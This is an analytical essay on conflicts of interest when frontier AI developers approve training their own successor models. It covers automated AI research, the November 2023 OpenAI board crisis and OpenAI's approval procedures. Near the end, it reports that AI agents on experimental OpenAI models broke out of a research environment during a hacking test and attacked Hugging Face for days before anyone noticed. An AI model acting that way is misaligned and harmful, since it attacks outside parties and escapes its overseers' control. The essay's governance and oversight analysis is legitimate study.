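# Conflicts of interest when frontier AI developers approve the training of their own successor models

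## What it means to approve the training of a successor model

Frontier developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. After finishing a model, a developer starts on a more capable successor model, and its existing models now do a good part of the work. Each company decides for itself whether to go ahead with a successor. The people who decide tend to own shares in the company, draw a salary from it or have staked their reputation on it, so they gain from approving the successor. They have a conflict of interest, and whether outsiders should trust their decisions is an open question.

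Prominent AI scientists have supported requiring human approval for the training of a successor model. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. The statement rules out any AI system that could copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also applies to the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, which covers a successor trained from scratch.

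The signatories did not specify which human must approve and assist. An engineer who types the command that starts a training run does both, and a chief executive or a government minister might too. On a literal reading, every frontier developer could claim to comply today. The signatories also asked governments to register large training runs and wanted developers to have to show that no red line would be crossed, but they did not assign anyone to judge whether a developer had shown it.

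In December 2025, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Anthropic, told the Guardian that he expected the choice whether to let AI systems train their own successors to come between 2027 and 2030. He called it in some ways the ultimate risk, because nobody knows where such a process ends up. Under present arrangements, the first people able to make this decision will be a few of Kaplan's colleagues or their counterparts at a rival company, although the newspaper presented it as a decision for humanity.

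### How a frontier model is made

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text by applying a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations to the text and a very long list of numbers, called weights. Researchers first run many small experiments to choose the network's size, data and training method. They then begin pre-training, in which the network processes an enormous collection of text split into small pieces called tokens. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero if p was 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and the cycle repeats on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers save copies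 of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way so they can halt a run and resume it later, losing little progress.

Pre-training produces a model that predicts text fluently. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train it to complete tasks. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program or another model scores the attempt. The algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks now involve running commands on computers, so a model can do damage during training. The recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models that the companies had not released publicly, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

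Internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model, often in their research, follows that stage or overlaps with it. Release to customers is the last stage. The order is not strict. Staff may try out early checkpoints, and several released models can share one pre-trained base, so where "a successor" begins depends partly on how the company counts its models.

A developer can approve or refuse at each of these points. It can decline to commit the chips, stop at a checkpoint, hold back reinforcement learning, or keep the model from its researchers or its customers. Release gets most of the public attention, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules that apply only at release do not cover the risks of automated research. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the company's recent gains in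 research speed were unreleased, and that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. If Anthropic had refused to sell these models, it could still have used them to help build the next one.

The company also loses more by refusing approval as development proceeds. Before pre-training, refusing means dropping a plan. Halfway through, it means idle chips and a delay. Once the model is finished, refusing to use or sell it forfeits the return on everything spent so far. This is a good reason to seek approval early. But at that stage nobody knows what the model will be able to do, because developers find that out by testing a trained model. An approval given before the run therefore rests on forecasts.

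### How models help build their successors

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI models contribute to all four, but unevenly. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants saw the most value from AI in areas that included engineering, especially coding. One participant from a frontier developer was using internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments for training future models. Developers also use models to filter training data and to grade other models' answers.

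Anthropic publishes the most figures on how much of its development work AI does. It reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it estimated AI involvement in its research as a whole in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, labelled "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude had reached AL4 in 26% of the company's AI R&D by August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

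In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post titled *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days' length under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security, reporting on the post, noted that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

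The companies measured all this themselves. Anthropic compiled its index from Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tested research judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and its best model proposed a better next step in 64% of them. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both results, the second in a footnote.

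METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has provided one outside check. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The scores came from Anthropic's own version of a public index. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence that its researchers saw but readers cannot.

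Experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about how much this matters. Some saw the start of recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one, which is then better at building the next. Others saw an ordinary advance in tools, like the move from machine code to programming languages. Even if the second group is right, the change affects what approval means. The Beijing scientists wanted both human approval and human assistance, and as people assist less, more depends on their approval. People at Anthropic do not approve the work step by step. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month, and about 50 cases a week went to a person for review.

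Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, which is too strong as a general rule. Officials sensibly approve bridges they could not design because some engineer understands the bridge, but in AI research there may be no such person. One Anthropic employee, in a remark the company published, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Chan and colleagues argue, however, that AI systems leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a human colleague's, and that automation could free researchers to do more checking. The companies decide whether to use the time that way.

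### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, set it out in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. The US Institute of Medicine built on it in a 2009 report, *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*. The Institute defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or action regarding a primary interest. The primary interest is the one the role exists to serve, such as the patient's health for a doctor or the validity of the findings for a researcher. Secondary interests include money, promotion, fame and favours to friends. There is nothing wrong with having secondary interests, such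 as a doctor's need for an income.

Thompson's definition depends on a person's circumstances. A surgeon who owns shares in a maker of hip implants has a conflict as soon as she must choose an implant, even if she then picks the best one. Thompson chose this standard because outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and a rule that required proof of bad faith would apply too late. METR's dealings with Anthropic show that a company with a conflict can still reach a conclusion that outside reviewers accept. Anthropic, which had every incentive to find the risk low, concluded in a February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's original evidence alone, but agreed after considering evidence that had come in since.

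People often use "conflict of interest" to mean other things. Bias is a tilt in judgement that may have nothing to do with gain, as when an engineer overrates a test because she designed it. An error is a wrong answer, and people with no stake in the outcome make plenty of them. Corruption means that someone has in fact made the decision to serve a secondary interest. An honest difference of values is harder to spot from outside. Someone who thinks that faster AI will cure diseases, and that this justifies a small chance of catastrophe, may approve a run that another person would refuse on the same evidence, even if neither owns shares in the company. Better measurement helps with errors, and an independent judge helps with conflicts of interest. Neither settles how much risk is worth taking or on whose behalf, and an outsider who replaces an insider brings her own values.

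Thompson and the Institute also graded conflicts by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. The likelihood depends on the size of the secondary interest, the closeness of the tie and the discretion of the person deciding. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people are affected and how much accountability there is. Approving a successor model rates as a serious conflict on nearly all of these factors. The sums are very large, the developers apply rules they wrote themselves, and everyone is exposed if the researchers who warn of an irreversible loss of control are right. Discretion is probably the easiest factor for a company to reduce.

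The medical model does not fit perfectly. Licensing boards enforce a doctor's duty to patients, but the directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, so profit is hardly a "secondary" interest for them. Safety counts as the primary interest here largely because the developers have said so in their safety frameworks (published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards). OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This duty is weaker than a doctor's because it does not require directors to put the public purpose first.

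The most obvious secondary interest is revenue, because next year's sales depend on the successor. Another is the share price. Fortune (2026), covering Anthropic's June essay, observed that the company was urging an industry-wide pause while valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public. Approvers who hold equity gain personally when the company's value rises. Career and prestige can also influence approvers without any payment, because few things build a researcher's reputation like training the best model in the world. Finally, racing pressure gives approvers an incentive to proceed because a competitor may get there first.

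The belief that one's own company is the safest is the hardest to classify, because whoever holds it experiences it as part of the primary interest. If the most careful developer ought to lead, then its revenue and its speed become safety measures too. Anthropic argues in its June essay that a slowdown which "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. It may well be right. But every developer can make the argument, they cannot all be the most careful, and for a company acting alone the argument always ends in favour of going ahead. (Anthropic also says it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.)

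The redactions in METR's assessment show the same mix of motives on a smaller scale. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them, saying the information was commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Interests can also favour refusing approval. A leading company might benefit from a pause that kept it ahead, and a safety researcher's standing may grow with the dangers she reports.

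### Who could hold which power

When companies say "oversight" or "review", they can mean any of four powers: approval, veto, advice or notice. If a person has the power of approval, the run cannot start until she says yes, so her silence stops it. With a veto, she can say no, but the run proceeds if she is silent, so a veto is worth little if she gets the file the evening before. With advice, the decision-maker must hear her but may then do the opposite. With notice, someone only has to tell her, in advance or afterwards. The registration that the Beijing scientists proposed would give governments notice of large runs and ways to control the distribution and operation of dangerous models, but not approval over training.

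Measuring whether a model has crossed a safety framework's threshold is also separate from deciding what to do about it, though someone typically has to do the first before anyone can do the second. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote after her colleagues' November assessment that Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked to her as if it had already been crossed. Her judgment does not bind Anthropic, which wrote the threshold, can rewrite it, and decides what follows from its policy. The published automation figures have even less force. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed a value at which these metrics would trigger limits, so Claude's 26% could become 60% without obliging anyone to act.

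Within a company, the executives, the board, the safety staff or a trust could approve the training of a successor model. Executives know the most about the run and usually gain the most from it. Boards can dismiss executives, but directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from the executives. Safety staff understand the tests, but they work for the people whose plans they would be blocking, and they often hold equity. A trust, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, can have members with no shares, but its power comes from choosing directors, which gives it little direct influence over any particular run. Automation may also leave fewer people to choose from. Chan and colleagues warn that if companies come to need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up deciding what to develop with little to check them.

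The case for leaving the decision with insiders is that they know things nobody else does. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders' information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. This is a reason to listen to insiders, but it also means that outsiders could do little to catch insiders who were wrong or dishonest. How much weight an approval deserves therefore depends on who decides, who can stop the run once it has started, who can remove the person who decides or the person who objects, and what each of them gains from approval. It also depends on what outsiders learn, and whether they learn it while a halt would still make a difference or only months later.

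## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and loses, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and most of those who had voted against him were leaving the board. Nobody seriously disputed the directors' legal power to dismiss him, and three of the four who voted to do so held no shares in the company. The episode is therefore a fair test of whether an independent board can hold out against people who gain from the company's growth.

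Many of the participants later testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival. Musk sued Altman and the company in 2024, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computers they wanted, so they created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. They capped what investors could earn. Someone who put $10 million into the first round could get back at most $1 billion, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

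The nonprofit's board governed the whole structure. Its directors had to serve OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. They had no duty to maximise investors' returns, and OpenAI told investors in its documents to think of their money as something like a donation.

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who later led the workshop report on automated AI research. OpenAI (2023) pointed out in its announcement of Altman's departure that the independent directors held no equity, so in Thompson's terms they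 lacked the most obvious secondary interest.

Even so, the directors could not have dismissed Altman much earlier. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, partly public as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year but had to wait until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened when several directors left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons as far as he could remember.

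### From Friday to Tuesday

The board announced on Friday that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay on as an employee. Brockman resigned the same day. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), three more people left within hours, including the director of research.

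Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting it happen would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer at that moment was "definitely" no.

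The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, did not know which side had approached the other first. As he remembered it, Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

By Sunday, Murati had been in contact with Altman about his return. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and within hours its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group.

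On Monday, employees published a letter calling on the board to resign and reinstate Altman. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which they said had promised them all jobs. Press reports that day counted more than 700 signatures from a staff of about 770. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, an automated digest of later reporting, gives a figure of over 750 but is a weak source for an exact number. Sutskever also signed. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning, in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, that he "deeply regretted" his part in the ouster and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. According to Fortune (2026), he said at the trial that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

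The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. But the old directors kept Altman and Brockman off the board and got Altman to accept an investigation into what had happened.

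Microsoft had no seat on the old board and no legal say over the new one, but it took part in choosing the new directors. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella acknowledged in court that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and rejected at least two. He described this input as suggestions. Microsoft soon received a seat on the board as a non-voting observer.

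### Shares, computers and the threat to leave

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares. According to press reports at the time, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital planned to buy them at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, a sale like this was the employees' main chance to turn them into cash. The dismissal put the sale in doubt.

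A mass departure would have done even more damage, because shares in an AI developer without its researchers are worth very little. Employees who wanted Altman back had a reason to sign the letter, and so did those who only wanted the company to survive. Each signature also made the company's collapse look more likely to employees who had not yet signed.

Money was probably not the only motive. The staff had lost a popular leader without explanation. Many would have given up valuable OpenAI shares by moving to Microsoft, unless Microsoft compensated them. Toner later said that employees had been led to believe they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these mattered. Even Sutskever's case is unclear. He testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend, and WIRED reported that by May 2026 his stake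 was worth about $7 billion and Brockman's about $30 billion. But he already held that equity when he voted to dismiss Altman, so it cannot by itself explain why he changed his mind.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was easier to see. It had put $13 billion into the company over five years, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, and OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres. When the judge asked whether OpenAI could have succeeded without a large investor, Sutskever replied, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." Nadella had complained in a 2022 email that it made no sense to spend so much without "control of destiny". He testified that if OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would still have had its position in the technology.

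Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's staff and already had the computers, which weakens the argument that letting OpenAI fail could have served its mission. A director who thought the work dangerous might reasonably have accepted the company's collapse if it had ended the work. But much of the research would have continued at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation that answers to its shareholders, and OpenAI's board could not have stopped it.

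Nadella's own account was more defensive. He said he feared that employees would leave en masse, and that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. The race between AI developers is usually cited in this debate as a reason for executives to approve the next model. In this case it also made the employees' threat to leave effective, because several rich companies would have been glad to hire them.

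### Why the directors acted

Outsiders quickly began to speculate about why the board had dismissed Altman. Musk publicly asked what had scared Sutskever enough to want Altman gone (Fortune, 2023), and a rumour spread that researchers had made an alarming breakthrough. Evidence that has emerged since does not support the rumour.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its research, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners.

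WilmerHale also found that the directors had accurately described their reasons in the announcement and had acted within their discretion. It faulted them for hurrying, for giving important stakeholders no advance notice, and for failing to hold a full inquiry or let Altman respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune (2024) took this to mean that the board should not have fired him, but the wording leaves open that his conduct justified dismissal without requiring it.

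Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, had a conflict of interest. They had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to go would have undone that deal. This does not make the findings wrong, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence, though he felt too far removed to judge the investigation. But OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot compare the conclusions with the evidence. The day the summary came out, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his seat.

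Toner and McCauley said the board could not do its job because it did not know what was going on. In a joint statement at the time, reproduced in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), they said that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". In May 2024, Toner added that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked.

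Toner's testimony two years later was similar. In the video shown to jurors, she gave no single cause for the dismissal and spoke of a "pattern of behavior" relating to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). She testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the board not hearing about things, the Daily Journal reported. Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge that Toner said the work of the company's internal safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

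OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board was supposed to assess models before release. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). If Campbell is right, Microsoft had bypassed OpenAI's own check, and the nonprofit's directors had to rely on Altman's staff to tell them.

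Sutskever's evidence is the most detailed and in some ways the most awkward for the board. At the independent directors' request he wrote a 52-page memo, which opened with the claim that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots, including those in a part about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, had to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Under questioning, Sutskever said that he had not spoken to the company's lawyer whose opinion was in dispute, and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had not checked other claims with the people they concerned because "it didn't occur to me". He said he came away believing in "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

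Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman denied under oath that he had been dishonest. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He blamed misunderstandings and criticised how the directors had removed him. In March 2024 he had conceded that he could have handled a dispute with one former director "with more grace and care".

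Nearly everyone here has an interest in the outcome. Toner and McCauley were defending the decision that cost them their seats. Sutskever owned a large part of OpenAI, had started a competitor, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. At his deposition, OpenAI's lawyer also asked about Toner's past association with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and about an article by Toner that Sutskever recalled as praising Anthropic. These ties do not show that Toner acted for Anthropic, but they do show that opponents can use a director's connections against them even if the director owns no shares.

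Most accounts agree that the directors stopped trusting what Altman told them. WilmerHale's finding that the dispute was not about product safety is compatible with Toner's claim that he misinformed the board about safety processes. A director may have no complaint about a particular product and still conclude that she cannot oversee a company whose chief executive does not tell her the truth. In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Taylor and Summers replied that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman. They answered a charge about product danger but said little about whether the board had been able to get the information it needed.

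### From a dismissal to a veto

The four directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive. As far as the testimony and the review show, no director in 2023 tried to block a training run, so applying the episode to successor models requires a further inference.

The pessimistic case is that a board may be unable to enforce a vote against training a successor model. If the chief executive refuses to stop, or quietly continues the training under another name, the directors' main remedy is to replace him. When OpenAI's board tried this in November 2023, the dismissal lasted four days. A chief executive who knows that his staff and his largest investor will bring him back has less reason to accept a veto. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to Associated Press, about ten times the price in the 2023 share sale, so its employees now have far more to lose from a board that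 obstructs the company.

However, the directors made mistakes that another board could avoid. They gave the staff no example of what Altman had done. They did not warn Microsoft, and Nadella said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour. They chose an interim chief executive who was soon discussing Altman's return. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, and in court he added that the board had received poor legal advice. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. A board that refused a training run based on published test results, under a procedure everyone had agreed to beforehand, would be in a much better position. It would also be asking for less, because employees would keep their leader, existing products would still sell, and a share sale might still go ahead at a lower price.

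But the directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever did not send his memo to Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". A board that depends on management for its information cannot easily build a case against management openly. Some of the poor preparation therefore resulted from the board's weak position, and better directors might have had the same problem.

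A standing right to approve each training run would remove part of this difficulty, because executives would have to submit the run to directors first, and directors could refuse without having to plan in secret. OpenAI's directors had no such right in 2023. If Toner is right about ChatGPT, they were not reliably told even about major public releases, and a training run is much easier to overlook than a product with millions of users. OpenAI has since given a safety committee of its nonprofit explicit authority to halt releases, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, observes that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it.

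The 2023 crisis is good evidence that a board can lose a fight over who runs the company when employees and the main investor unite against it. It is much weaker evidence about whether a board could refuse to train a particular model if it had prepared its case, because the directors gave the staff no safety argument to accept or reject. Neither better preparation nor a right to approve training would have prevented Microsoft from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. The board's refusal would have bound only OpenAI, and its researchers could still have moved to Microsoft, which owned the computers OpenAI used.

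## How OpenAI approved, paused and restarted training in 2026

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had no standing procedure for refusing a model. OpenAI published the first version of one a few weeks later, and in 2025 it promised two state attorneys general that a committee of its nonprofit could halt a release. In July 2026 the company's models attacked another firm, which seriously tested these arrangements. Over the next three months OpenAI twice paused and restarted some of its most advanced training, and it abandoned the release of a finished model.

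### The chain on paper

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, its rule is to "halt further development".

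The self-improvement thresholds bear most directly on successor models. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of the second sign is the step from o1 to o3 compressed into about four weeks. OpenAI calls this sign a lagging indicator. At four weeks per generation, three months of confirmation would mean three new generations of models before anyone had to stop.

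OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but it must do so on its own initiative.

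The advisory group is weak even as an adviser. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who can decide the group's position alone. Leadership can also decide without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, does not have the ability to "filibuster". This rule can reasonably be defended, because a group able to delay any decision indefinitely would have great power without being accountable for the results. The rule also lets a chief executive stop a model without waiting for a meeting, but it means that an adviser who objects to a model cannot delay it.

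OpenAI's rules also allow for racing pressure. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's second version, the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

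Most of this procedure concerns deployment. The advisory group must review each deployment that the framework covers, including those of some models that only staff will use. It can also examine a model partway through training if forecasts indicate severe risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. Under this document, a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use". The document does not specify who gives the approval, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

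### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the change. They agreed not to object in return for conditions that California set out in a memorandum and Delaware in a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has criticised the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. In its view, the most important is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

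This rule goes further than ordinary public benefit corporation law, under which directors balance shareholders' profit against the public benefit. It removes profit from the directors' duties where it conflicts most with safety, but it does not address a director's own shares, friendships or ambitions. It also binds directors, while the Preparedness Framework lets the chief executive delegate a decision to a subordinate who is not on any board.

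The attorneys general also secured the position of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even when the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Delaware said the committee would "oversee and review" the development of the technology (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

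Weissman's point is stronger because the two boards overlap. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board. The chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but the other committee members can also be directors of the company whose decisions they review. Directors who attend the company's meetings hear about problems sooner, and the 2023 board suffered badly from not hearing about them. But a director who supported a product plan on the company's board may find it awkward to oppose it for the foundation.

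OpenAI's structure keeps outside investors away from the decisions of the foundation's committee, but the foundation also owns a large minority stake in the company. Its assets may lose value if the committee halts a valuable release.

### Whether the committee can stop a training run

The 2025 agreements explicitly grant the power to halt a release but are less clear about the start of a training run. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee oversight of safety in "model development and deployment", and "development" naturally includes training. The memorandum also refers to an "effective approval right" on safety. The foundation's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions under the Preparedness Framework, which would surely include a decision to continue developing a model at the Critical threshold.

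A determined chair could therefore argue that the committee has the power to block a training run. Management could answer that the only halt the attorneys general gave as an example was of a release, and that a general power of oversight does not include control over each experiment. Nobody appears to have tested this. On the most natural reading, the committee can clearly block a release and can arguably block training.

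The committee has no standing right to approve training, because none of these rules requires managers to submit a run and wait for the committee's consent. If it does not know about a run, the run goes ahead. A veto over release does not fill this gap, because the company's researchers can still use an unreleased model to develop its successor.

### Stopping and starting, July to October

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep them inside its research environment. According to California's later court complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state also notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. (METR later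 investigated how the agents had behaved.)

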